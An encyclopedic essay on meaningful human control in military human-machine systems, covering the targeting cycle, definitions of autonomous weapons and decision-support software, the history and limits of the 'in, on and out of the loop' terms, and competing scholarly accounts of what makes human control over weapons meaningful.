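# Meaningful human control and the quality of human agency in military human-machine systems

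## The terms: autonomous weapons, targeting and the human in, on or out of the loop

Meaningful human control means human control over the use of force that is good enough to meet legal and moral demands. The British organisation Article 36 brought the phrase into arms-control debate in 2013, and governments, soldiers, lawyers and campaigners have disagreed since about what it requires. Armed forces now use software to sift intelligence, propose targets and, in some weapons, pick the target and fire. People still take part in all of this, so the question is how good the person's part is when a person and a machine use force together.

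Much of the vocabulary for discussing that question is older than the AI systems it now describes, and several of the words have more than one meaning. This section begins with how militaries choose and attack targets.

### How armed forces choose a target

A strike comes near the end of a long staff process, which the US military teaches as a cycle of six phases. The phases in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Targeting School Student Guide* are the commander's objectives, target development, capabilities analysis, the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and assessment.

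Targeting starts with the commander stating what the operation should achieve. The staff then works out which effects would bring that about. In target development, analysts look for people, places and equipment whose loss would produce those effects, establish what each one is, and list them in order of priority. A mistake at this stage affects every later one. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) discusses a 230-page Pentagon manual on the subject, according to which careless work at this stage can have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies.

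In capabilities analysis, the staff matches a weapon to the target and estimates the harm to civilians nearby. Van Hoofstat (2017) works through an example in a set of slides. The target is an enemy headquarters whose loss would weaken a force that attacks civilians in Tripoli. The intelligence comes from human sources and intercepted signals, and the weapon is a Mk-82, a 500-pound bomb. Collateral damage estimation has five levels. The slides pair the first four with distances that shrink from 500 metres to 20, and the fifth is an estimate of casualties. The estimate for the headquarters reaches level five, where the entry is "D:250, N:12", evidently the casualties to expect by day and by night. The slides accordingly restrict the attack to night. The estimate for a barracks later in the slides stops at level two.

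NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), requires choosing the target with the least risk of collateral damage when targets offer a similar military advantage. The United States entered a reservation against that wording, so even close allies do not follow identical rules for this choice.

Legal advisers review the target, and a commander with the necessary authority approves or refuses the strike and assigns a unit to it. The unit plans the mission, finds the target again, checks that nothing important has changed, and attacks. Analysts then assess the damage and judge whether another attack is needed. If it is, the cycle begins again. The process can take a staff weeks for a building or minutes for a moving vehicle. Soldiers call the part from identifying a target to striking it the kill chain.

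Software is already used in most of these phases, and some of it has been for a long time. An older edition of the US targeting doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60*, included an appendix on targeting automation. AI matters most in target development, where there was more video and intercepted communication than the staff could analyze. Joseph Votel, the retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, said in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that his people often left a lot of information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts. *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming* (Nurkin and Siegel, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, lists identifying and ranking targets among the uses of AI, as well as recommending a weapon, which is part of capabilities analysis.

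The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it, so the latest public edition is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). Bloomberg News read the new text, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to the report, the new doctrine describes present practice as one in which "a human initiates actions" and envisages systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It anticipates that AI will corroborate intelligence by comparing what several platforms have collected. Under the doctrine, commanders are responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks, whatever automated tool their staff uses.

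### Autonomous weapons, decision support and teaming

In the engagement phase, the software can be inside the weapon itself. An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. United Nations texts add the word "lethal" and use the abbreviation LAWS. The definition comes from a US directive of November 2012, which the Pentagon replaced in January 2023 with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). At that time states had no agreed international definition, and people in the international debate commonly used the US one, according to *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The 2023 directive removed the word "human" before "operator", but its glossary defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*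 (2023) noted.

The definition depends on what the weapon does, not on its shape or software. A remotely piloted drone is not an AWS if a person chooses the target and fires, and some autonomous weapons contain no AI. In practice, according to a November 2026 account by Anews, the person operating an AWS may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where.

People disagree about whether the US Navy's Phalanx, first installed in 1980, is an autonomous weapon. This ship's gun detects, evaluates and tracks an incoming missile, fires at it, and checks whether it has been destroyed. Under the Pentagon's definition, the Phalanx is an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon, and the directive exempts such weapons from its special senior review when they defend a crewed ship against sudden or massed attack. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), the report that brought the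 subject to a wide public, classed it as automatic instead. The report used the roboticist Noel Sharkey's distinction between automatic machines, which run a set sequence in a structured setting, and autonomous ones, which adjust to an open and unstructured setting. So people who agree on every fact about the gun may still disagree about whether navies have had autonomous weapons for more than forty years or such weapons do not exist yet.

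An AI decision support system (AI DSS) is software that analyses data, nominates targets or proposes actions, and leaves the formal decision to a person. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, divides the work of such systems into describing, predicting and prescribing. Describing means combining data from many sensors into one picture, predicting means using patterns in past data to estimate the probability of future events, and prescribing means recommending a course of action. The best-known AI DSS, the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir, shows commanders a digital map of the battlefield. By March 2026 the US military was using it in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

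The distinction between an AWS and an AI DSS matters legally in the United States because the Pentagon's directive covers weapons but excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". It therefore does not cover a program that ranks targets for a commander. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that a software-driven kill chain should itself count as a weapon system.

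Human-machine teaming is the military term for organising people and automated systems to do a task together. Nurkin and Siegel divide it into four elements, which are the humans, the machines, their interactions and the interfaces they use to interact. The usual example is the "loyal wingman", a fairly cheap uncrewed aircraft that flies ahead of a crewed fighter. The fighter's pilot assigns tasks to several of them, and they scout, jam radars, draw fire or strike. On 1 October 2026 the acting US Army secretary ordered faster fielding of this kind of teaming, by fiscal year 2028. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes the larger push that includes this order.

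Nurkin and Siegel want the term to include software without a physical body. Under that usage, an analyst using Maven is also part of a team. The term describes how people and machines divide work, so it can apply to both an AWS and an AI DSS. An uncrewed wingman that picked its own targets would be both an autonomous weapon and a team member.

### In, on and out of the loop

The loop terms classify systems by what a person does once the machine is running. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the system can attack by itself while a person supervises and can veto. With the human out of the loop (sometimes called "off the loop"), nobody takes part after activation.

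South Korea's SGR-1 sentry gun, installed for testing along the border with North Korea in 2010, has a human in the loop. It detects people with heat and motion sensors and alerts a command centre, where a soldier decides whether to fire, although an engineering journal reported that the gun also had an automatic mode. The C-RAM, a land-based relative of the Phalanx that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, is usually an example of a system with a human on the loop, since its operator in practice holds a veto. As an example of humans out of the loop, Bode cites reports from Ukraine of loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) using force in the last stage of flight without human approval.

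Definitions of an AWS differ on which of these positions they cover. The Pentagon counts a supervised weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further input, so a system with a human on the loop is an AWS in American policy. Bode uses the term for systems with no human in or on the loop. Human Rights Watch takes a middle position and calls a supervised weapon "fully autonomous" when the supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop.

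The term "loop" comes from engineering. In a control loop, a device measures something, compares it with the desired value, makes a correction, and measures again. *Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) traces the vocabulary through old technical reports to American engineers of the 1950s who were trying to make missile fire control steadier and more precise. They treated a man tracking a target as one component of the loop, but no equation could describe him because he kept adapting. In 1954 two of the engineers, Birmingham and Taylor, advised designers to require nothing more complex of him than the behaviour of "a simple amplifier". The earliest printed use of "human in the loop" that Anderson and Fort found is in a 1958 report from the US Naval Research Laboratory. By 1963 Joseph Shea, who managed the Apollo programme, was calling "man out of the loop" a catchphrase. "On the loop" came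 later, and the first use Anderson and Fort found, from 2000, concerns touch-feedback devices for exploring virtual museum objects, not supervision.

The terms kept changing in meaning. Anderson and Fort list ten senses of "human in the loop", including the one common in machine learning, where it means a person who helps train an algorithm. Two people who promise a human in the loop may therefore mean different things.

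The US Air Force used the terms in roughly their present military sense when it predicted that humans would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions. Human Rights Watch quoted that forecast in a November 2012 report and classified all robotic weapons by whether a human was in, on or out of the loop. The Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomous weapons two days later. Lawyers adopted the language at once, and Schmitt and Thurnher's *Out of the Loop* opens with the Human Rights Watch report. After UN expert meetings in 2014 and 2015, the meanings of "autonomous" and "meaningful human control" were still in dispute, but The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars* described the loop terms as "widely accepted". DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, still defines the loop terms in much the same way.

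The Conversation's article also separates two loops that the usual terms combine. In the policy loop, people write the rules that a weapon will follow, and in the firing loop, a person or machine carries out those rules when selecting targets and firing. The terms "in", "on" and "out of the loop" describe the firing loop. A weapon with nobody in its firing loop still has people in its policy loop, and those who hold that control can be exercised beforehand are referring to the work of writing the rules.

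### The legal duties and the person who carries them

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, places three main duties on attackers. Distinction requires them to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate. The duty of precaution requires them to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

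These duties bind people and the states and armed groups they act for, not machines. The Department of Defense puts the obligation on "persons who authorize the use of, direct the use of, or operate" such weapons. Human Rights Watch, which wants a ban, likewise observes that nobody could punish a robot for a crime. In the Tripoli example, software could produce the figure of twelve casualties, but a person answers for the judgement of whether twelve is excessive. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns against replacing such qualitative judgements with probabilistic outputs. The current dispute is over whether a person must make the judgement for each attack or can make it earlier by limiting where, when and against what a weapon may act.

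Anyone who makes such judgements with a machine's help is open to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and miss its errors. An analyst may accept a wrong label, such as a school marked as a barracks, or overlook something because the software raised no alert. Relying on a tool that is usually right becomes a bias when people give its output more weight than it deserves and stop looking for evidence of a mistake, or explain that evidence away.

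Human presence, control and agency are often treated as synonyms but need separate definitions. A human is present when someone has a place in the process, whatever that person knows or can do. A human has control when that person's decisions determine whether, when and against what the weapon uses force. Human agency is the capacity to understand a system and foresee its effects, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in ways that affect how the system is used.

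## Why the loop says little about the quality of control

A loop label records only a person's presence, not their control or agency. It does not show what the person who approved an attack knew, how long the decision took or whether they could realistically have refused. Lawyers, philosophers and soldiers have based several criticisms of the loop terms on these omissions. Some apply to any use of the terms, and others only to careless use.

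### Presence without the capacity to decide

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define the human in the loop as an individual involved in one particular decision that a person and an algorithm make together. They based this definition on how lawmakers usually think and deliberately did not require the person to be effective. It covers both a commander who weighs an algorithm's recommended target and rejects it and someone who approves whatever appears on the screen. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, borrows an extreme case from Article 36, in which a person presses a "fire" button each time a light comes on and knows nothing else. That person is still in the loop, because the weapon fires only with human approval.

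Control is only nominal when a human formally decides but lacks the time, information or cognitive capacity to make a real decision. Lacking any one of these is enough. The person at the button has only nominal control because they have no information. A C-RAM operator may have a good radar picture but almost no time, and a former operator whom DiNapoli quotes thought the job was reaching the limits of human reaction. An analyst with a full file and a free hour may still be too exhausted to weigh the contents.

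Outsiders may not notice that control is nominal. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) therefore ask both whether a human is in the loop of an automated decision and whether one appears to be. In some systems, people do work that customers credit to a machine. For example, workers in Colombia directed a food-delivery robot on a Californian campus. The paper calls the opposite mismatch, where a human only appears to be in the loop, "skeuomorphic humanity". Designers use "skeuomorphic" for a feature that outlives its function, such as the shutter click of a phone camera. One form of skeuomorphic humanity is a real person with no power over the outcome. The paper's example is a clerk at a vehicle registration office who must turn away a driver for bringing a digital insurance card instead of a paper one. The clerk has time and information but no authority to make an exception.

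They see two harms in this. People try to appeal to someone who cannot help them, and the public never debates whether it wants the decision automated, because it does not know that the decision already is. The first harm applies poorly to war, where nobody can appeal against a strike beforehand, but the second is a close fit, because a parliament told that a person approves every strike may never ask how much software contributed to choosing the targets.

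Stricter definitions of the loop terms can meet this objection. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues count a person as in the loop only if that person has some meaningful influence on particular cases. Under the European data-protection guidance they follow, a "token gesture" does not count as human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Crootof argued in an earlier article that weapons with nominal human involvement are "effectively autonomous". On any of these definitions, the person at the fire button is not in the loop. But somebody must then find out whether the approver had enough time, information and authority, and the label only summarizes what they found.

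Davidovic (2022) argues in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* that this inquiry is harder than it looks. Developers test a weapon together with its trained operators. If they perform badly together, the developers often change the screen or the training until operators reliably accept the outcome the developers think is right. Davidovic imagines software that estimates how likely an object is to be a legitimate target. Testers distrust it whenever the object is next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't one. The developers remove the misleading detail, and the testers then accept the software's correct answers. Davidovic doubts that people steered in this way have meaningful control.

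Her example does not settle the matter, because the software in it was right and the new screen saved the testers from a mistake. The important case is when the other object really is a school bus. If the developers have removed the only cue that would reveal it, the operator's approval adds nothing. A high approval rate does not show whether operators are checking, because they will approve nearly everything if the software is nearly always right, and also if they have stopped checking. A unit could find out by mixing known false targets into the queue and counting how many the operators reject.

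### Choices made before the last step

Crootof and colleagues object that the usual definition leaves out the people who design the software, choose its training data, decide what question it should answer and act on the result. They add that regulation then tends to leave these people out too. Their military example is a 2018 statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which advised states to define autonomous weapons by autonomy in selecting and attacking targets. That wording omits the people who build, train and use target-recommendation software. Similarly, European data-protection law's limits on "solely automated" decisions apply to the final decision, so they can miss an earlier automated step that has already narrowed the choice. In targeting, an officer who lowers the confidence score at which software nominates a target could add hundreds of entries to a list without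 approving any strikes.

Focusing on the last step also affects who takes the blame. On 21 August 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. As DiNapoli recounts, steering control had passed by accident from one station on the bridge to another, which confused the crew. The Navy blamed complacency, overconfidence and failure to follow procedure, and charged the captain with homicide. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made such errors more likely. In the mode the crew was using, people at another station could take over the steering without the helm's consent. According to a news investigation that DiNapoli cites, nobody responsible for developing or installing the system faced any known consequences.

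*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had limited control absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system's reputation and the people behind it.

Her main case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as planned. A relief valve then opened and jammed, so water that should have cooled the core drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times*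 ran a front-page headline attributing the accident mainly to human error. But the plant's managers had known for weeks that the pipe the workers were trying to unclog was causing trouble, and they had kept the reactor running.

Elish accepts that the operators' actions led to the accident and made it worse, but objects that they took more blame than their control justified. She chose famous accidents and read their press coverage, so her cases show how an operator can come to be blamed this way, but not how often it happens.

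A defender of the loop can reply that the last step deserves special attention because it is the last chance to prevent harm. The duty of precaution supports this reply, since a designer who left years earlier cannot call off an attack. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues exclude designers from their definition for a related reason. Every technology has people behind it, so a term that included all of them would not distinguish one system from another. The objection shows that regulators should also examine earlier choices, as later lifecycle models aim to do, but it does not justify paying less attention to the person who approves the strike.

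### Many people, many machines and changeable settings

A targeting staff includes many people and machines, although the loop is usually pictured with one of each. At Project Convergence 2020, a US Army demonstration that DiNapoli describes, TITAN combined data from various sources, Prometheus recognised threats and generated coordinates, and FIRESTORM matched targets with weapons. An officer who approves the final match is in FIRESTORM's loop whether or not anyone has checked the coordinates from Prometheus.

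Lawmakers who add a person to such an arrangement often fall into what Crootof and colleagues call the MABA-MABA trap, named after lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". They assume that the combined system will have the strengths of both and no new weaknesses. Handovers are a common new weakness. American regulators found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact, which left a human formally driving but with no time to react.

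Combined systems can also do well. Crootof and colleagues mention chess, where teams of humans and computers for a time beat either playing alone. So nobody can tell from the word "loop" whether adding a person will help. Davidovic concludes that if tests show a weapon makes fewer mistakes without a human approver, safety is no longer a reason to keep one. People who object to machines choosing whom to kill could still object, since their objection does not rest on error rates.

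Some systems also change category with their settings. Aegis, a combat system on US Navy ships, has four levels of autonomy. Davidovic explains that a commander chooses a setting for each kind of threat, so the system may wait for approval against one threat and fire by itself at another. Whether Aegis has a human in the loop therefore depends on the setting. The commander who picks the settings may have more influence on what the ship attacks than the sailor at the console, but "in", "on" and "out of the loop" all describe the sailor. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses a separate label, "human-in-command", for people like the commander who determine what an AI system does at a high level, and treats it as a view from above the other three labels.

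A rule can address this difficulty by applying to a mode instead of a machine, for example by requiring approval for every engagement of a crewed aircraft. The rule must then also state who may change the mode, or a crew could avoid it by switching modes.

### Where the loop begins and ends

Even with the settings fixed, someone has to decide which activity counts as the loop. Crootof and colleagues use the lift as an example. If the task is moving the cabin to the requested floor, lifts have had no human in the loop since they stopped having operators, but if the task includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in the loop. DiNapoli finds the same ambiguity in the loyal wingman drone. A US Air Force secretary compared the fighter pilot to someone calling plays in American football, which may sound like a human in the loop, but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO,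 considered a human who gives only the initial order to be out of the loop.

"The loop" can mean one engagement, one mission or a whole campaign. A pilot who sends a wingman to destroy the radars in a valley has decided on the mission, but perhaps not on any individual radar. Marra and McNeil, two legal writers whom DiNapoli cites, pointed out in 2012 that a machine repeats its own cycle of observing and acting hundreds or thousands of times in a mission. No one proposes that a person approve each cycle, which would be impossible.

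When Richard Moyes of Article 36 introduced meaningful human control, he applied it to individual attacks. Heather Roff, who later worked on the concept with him, explains in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* that this focus was meant to limit a weapon in time and space so that people could anticipate its effects. She now considers the loop an unhelpful construct. In her view, human control consists of the rules and processes by which people govern the use of force. It never required physical control of a weapon after release, which nobody has had over any weapon, from the sling to the nuclear missile. She thinks it illogical to prefer an unguided bomb to a more accurate autonomous weapon merely because a human pressed the button.

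Roff's historical comparison with the sling shows that control before release can be enough in some cases, but not how much of the choice of target a person may hand over. A slinger picks the target and loses control only over the stone's flight, while the user of an autonomous weapon also gives up the choice of the particular target. Roff herself treats the question of what may be delegated as the real difficulty.

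Davidovic goes further and sees no significant moral difference between picking one target and drawing a box on a map and defining the targets inside it, provided the evidence is equally good. Much depends on that condition. Evidence about one person with a rocket launcher concerns that person now. When a weapon will apply a description later, the quality of the evidence also depends on who else might fit the description or enter the box in the meantime. Such evidence can be excellent for a small area and a short time, but it gets worse as the area or the time grows.

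### Two invented cases

An invented example shows how far a person's position in the loop and the quality of their control may diverge. An analyst has 50 minutes to deal with 100 targets that software has nominated, and nobody reviews her approvals. A naval commander releases a weapon that searches a 4-by-5-kilometre patch of sea for 30 minutes, attacks the first enemy fast attack boat it detects, and switches itself off if it finds none. An aircraft has just confirmed that there is no vessel in the patch or within 20 kilometres of its edge. Nobody supervises the weapon after release.

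| | Analyst: in the loop | Commander: out of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 100 | 1 |
| Time per decision | 30 seconds | 20 minutes (1,200 seconds) |
| Information held | One image, a location and a confidence score; the full file takes 10 minutes to read | A fresh survey of the area, the weapon's test record, and the speeds and signatures of the enemy's boats |
| Power to stop | Can refuse any nomination | None for 30 minutes after release |

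Suppose that ten of the analyst's nominations are wrong and that only reading the full file would reveal each error. In 50 minutes she can read five files. If she picks the five at random, she has a 58 per cent chance of finding none of the errors. On average she will catch half an error and approve nine and a half. So although she can refuse a nomination, she will rarely have a reason to.

The commander can work out what might go wrong. To enter the patch before the weapon switches off, a vessel would have to cover 20 kilometres in half an hour, a speed of about 22 knots. A fishing boat at 10 knots would cover only 9 kilometres. Enemy boats that do 40 knots could arrive in time, as could a fast rescue launch. If the weapon mistook the launch for an enemy boat, the commander could not intervene. The analyst has the advantage here because she can still refuse a target.

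Different numbers could give the analyst better control than the commander, even though she would still be in the loop and the commander would still be out of it. With two nominations in the same 50 minutes, she could read both files and think about them. If the commander's weapon stayed active for twelve hours, a 10-knot fishing boat from outside the surveyed belt could arrive after about 65 minutes, so the survey would be useless for most of the period.

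These numbers were chosen to support the argument. They prove that control can be good from outside the loop and bad from inside it, but they don't measure how often either occurs. Few battlefields are as simple as an empty patch of sea, and a commander in a city could not make the same calculation.

### What the loop terms do well

The loop terms have lasted partly because people can write them into rules. Crootof and colleagues grant that the human in the loop is a concrete, identifiable person whom the law can address, and that a narrow focus is sometimes useful. In 2024 the White House forbade federal agencies to use AI intended to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Officials can understand that prohibition at once, whereas a rule requiring adequate understanding throughout a complex system would be harder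 to apply and more open to dispute.

Requiring approval also prevents full delegation, and it does some good even when the approver judges badly, because it slows the process. At 30 seconds a target, the hypothetical analyst can approve at most 120 targets an hour. Without her, only the software's speed and the supply of weapons would limit the pace. Crootof and colleagues call this a friction role, one of nine purposes a human in the loop may serve. Others include correcting errors, protecting the dignity of those affected and providing someone to hold accountable. These purposes can conflict, because the delay that friction requires could keep an approver from stopping an incoming rocket in time. If a rule requires a human without stating the purpose, the people who design the job have to guess it.

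A weaker defence of the loop is that it identifies a responsible person. This gives an investigator a place to start, but Elish's cases show that the inquiry may also end there, with an operator who could not have known what was wrong. Holding the approver responsible is fair only if they had the time, information and authority to decide well, so this defence depends on conditions that the label "in the loop" does not cover.

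Careful drafting can deal with changeable settings and the size of the loop, because a rule can specify a mode and a unit of attack, but nominal control and choices made before the last step are harder to address. A state could comply with the wording of "a human must approve each attack" by hiring the hypothetical analyst, and the rule would not apply to the person who gave her 100 targets and 50 minutes.

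DiNapoli argues that the Pentagon should stop assessing AI by the human's position in the loop and instead ask whether a human can understand and shape a system's outcomes. He does not require that anyone be able to intervene after activation, because he thinks that condition is too narrow and inconsistent with what states already do. The commander in the original example would probably pass his test, and the analyst would fail. Both would fail a test that required a human decision on every attack, the analyst because her decisions are only nominal and the commander because nobody decides whether to attack the particular boat.

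## What makes human control meaningful: the main accounts

Whether the naval commander in the earlier example had meaningful control depends on the test used. Researchers have proposed several tests, and under all of them a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on lacks meaningful control. The tests differ on whether anyone must be able to intervene after a weapon's release and whether the weapon must respond to the considerations that would stop a careful soldier. Official wordings, such as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the Red Cross's emphasis on control over a weapon's effects, address some of the same issues.

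### Control over each attack

In their 2013 appeal to the British government, Moyes and Article 36 explained only briefly what control over individual attacks meant. They took it to cover when, where and how people use weapons, what or whom they attack, and with what effects, according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016).

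Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, filled in the detail for delegates to the UN talks. They proposed four elements:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use.
- A person acts in time, and timely intervention remains possible.
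- People are accountable to a certain standard.

The list is based on the idea that a weapon is a tool for turning someone's intention into an outcome in a particular place. A user who does not know the intention, the tool or the place cannot predict the outcome. Prediction is also harder when the weapon is less reliable, the surroundings are more complex, or the weapon operates over a larger area or for a longer time. Accountability is on the list because people take more care when they expect to face consequences.

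The third element is less strict than it sounds, because Roff and Moyes allow the intervention to come from another system or process as well as from a human, and they let "timely" mean anything from picoseconds to days. A timer that switches a weapon off could presumably count as intervention.

Roff and Moyes are stricter about the unit of control, which they take to be the individual attack. They infer that people must judge the legality of each attack at the tactical level, because Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions puts the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In their view, a general who orders a campaign cannot make that judgement, and a weapon must not go from one attack to the next without a human order. They fear that armies will otherwise stretch the word "attack" to cover whole operations, and that commanders will then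 make legal judgements about places they know almost nothing about.

The philosopher Wood (2026) objects in *Autonomous and AI-enabled Systems* that requiring human control over individual attacks is a "ban in disguise". A rule that requires a person's involvement in each engagement excludes every autonomous weapon by definition. It would also exclude anti-missile guns that navies have used for decades, and perhaps any munition that splits into several warheads with separate targets.

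Roff and Moyes can answer Wood's objection, because they accept that one attack may involve several uses of force against several objects. On their account, a ship's gun that shoots down a salvo of missiles is carrying out one attack, which a person ordered. But this answer depends heavily on where one attack ends, and they leave open how close together the targets must be and how long an attack may last. Wood's objection has more force against Human Rights Watch, which wrote in 2016 that only a ban could guarantee meaningful control.

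Cook argues in *Taming Killer Robots* that this openness makes the standard "useless, and potentially harmful" until someone refines it. Roff and Moyes had already argued that "meaningful" only marks a need for further work, and that where to draw the line is a political choice. That is a fair position for a paper addressed to diplomats, but it does not help an officer who has to decide whether strikes on two bridges five kilometres apart count as one attack or two.

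### Starting from weapons already in use

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, examined how people use existing weapons and identified three components of their control. First, operators make "informed, conscious decisions" about using the weapon. Second, they have enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context. Third, developers have designed and tested the weapon, and operators have received training, so that control is effective. The study's publisher, the Washington think tank CNAS (2015), specified testing in "a realistic operating environment" in a statement to the UN talks that April.

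CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons at the UN* (2015) lists three purposes for the components: accountability, moral responsibility and the ability to control the weapon safely. An argument published in Just Security holds that a definition of control should start from present practice because campaigners mostly worry about future weapons. If the definition rules out large numbers of weapons that armed forces have used without controversy for decades, it has missed whatever is new about autonomy.

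None of the components requires anyone to watch a weapon after its release. A crew that fires a homing missile at a ship it has identified can satisfy all three, even though it cannot call the missile back.

Decades without controversy may show only that nobody looked closely. Roff and Moyes leave open how far present practice should set expectations, since people already have limited control over some existing systems. Horowitz and Scharre can reply that their components are a standard that actual users may not meet. For example, a gun operator who does not know what is on the radar screen lacks the second component, even if the gun is forty years old and familiar.

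That reply works for weapons that act quickly, but the three components do not settle the case of a weapon that searches for hours, because information that was sufficient at launch goes out of date. If the information must be sufficient for the whole period in which the weapon may fire, the naval commander has control throughout a 30-minute search but loses it at some point during a twelve-hour one. If it must be sufficient only at the moment of release, she has control in both cases.

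### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, complained that policy-makers and engineers had a principle but no theory of what it meant. They took one from the philosophy of free will. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for what they do even if their actions have causes, provided they have the right kind of control. In 1998 the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza called this "guidance control". A person has guidance control over an action if it comes from a mechanism that is the person's own and responds to reasons. A driver who would brake on seeing a child has such control even when no child appears.

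This theory suits automated systems because it does not treat every delegation to a machine as a loss of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned its two parts into two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Tracing requires that people can always trace the outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation who understands what the system can do and their own responsibility for it. The two philosophers wrote these as design requirements because ethical objections have little effect once a product is finished.

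One checks tracking by changing a reason and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes with it. If the enemy moves a radar next to a school, a careful commander would hold fire, so a system that tracks her reasons would too. One checks tracing by taking an outcome and looking for a person with the right understanding. A system can pass one check and fail the other. Software that avoids every school might pass the tracking check but fail the tracing check because nobody in the army understands it. A landmine fails the tracking check because it responds to almost no reasons, even though the soldier who laid it knows exactly what it does.

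In a passage that Wood quotes, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that autonomous weapons will fail the tracking condition. They argue that such weapons cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires and are not flexible enough to adjust to everything in their surroundings that matters morally.

Wood thinks it is too much to require a machine to track reasons. In his example, he sets his office thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, forgetting that a colleague who needs a warmer room for medical reasons is coming to a meeting. The thermostat has no information about the colleague, but Wood still controls it, and if the colleague falls ill, Wood is at fault for forgetting. He reaches the same conclusion about a more advanced thermostat that senses how warm he feels and cools the room because he is wearing a thick sweater. The law doesn't require weapons to track reasons either,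 and a rifle can't do so.

The thermostat shows that a device can be under control without grasping reasons. It does not clearly refute tracking, because the condition can apply to the device together with the people and procedures around it. A soldier with a rifle responds to reasons until a moment before the bullet lands. When a weapon searches for two hours with no link to anyone, new reasons can arise that neither the weapon nor any person can act on. On this reading, tracking comes in degrees, and an autonomous weapon could largely satisfy it if its search were short and its surroundings stable. This conclusion is more permissive than the one tracking's inventors drew.

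### The responsibility gap

Much of the interest in control comes from the fear of a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. A weapon could cause terrible harm and nobody would deserve the blame, because everyone involved had behaved reasonably and nobody had enough control.

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) describe the legal form of the responsibility gap. Suppose a weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier had done it. To convict anyone, a criminal court must find intent or knowledge. The commander might say that nobody could have foreseen the weapon's bizarre perceptual error. The programmers, the manufacturer and the officials who reviewed the weapon might say that they had limited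 roles, or that nobody can test for every battlefield. All of them may be telling the truth, in which case no one is guilty. In the authors' view, making the state pay compensation does not fill the gap, because compensation repairs harm but does not condemn and punish a person as criminal law does.

The commander's defence depends on what she could know. Amoroso and Tamburrini use a definition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order she can give such that

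1. the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations if she gave the order, and
2. the outcome would not occur in those situations if she did not give it.

The commander can rely on this only if the battlefield is similar to her picture of it. She may be confident of that in a desert, but not in a city where enemy soldiers, civilians and other machines keep reacting to one another, so her control there is doubtful.

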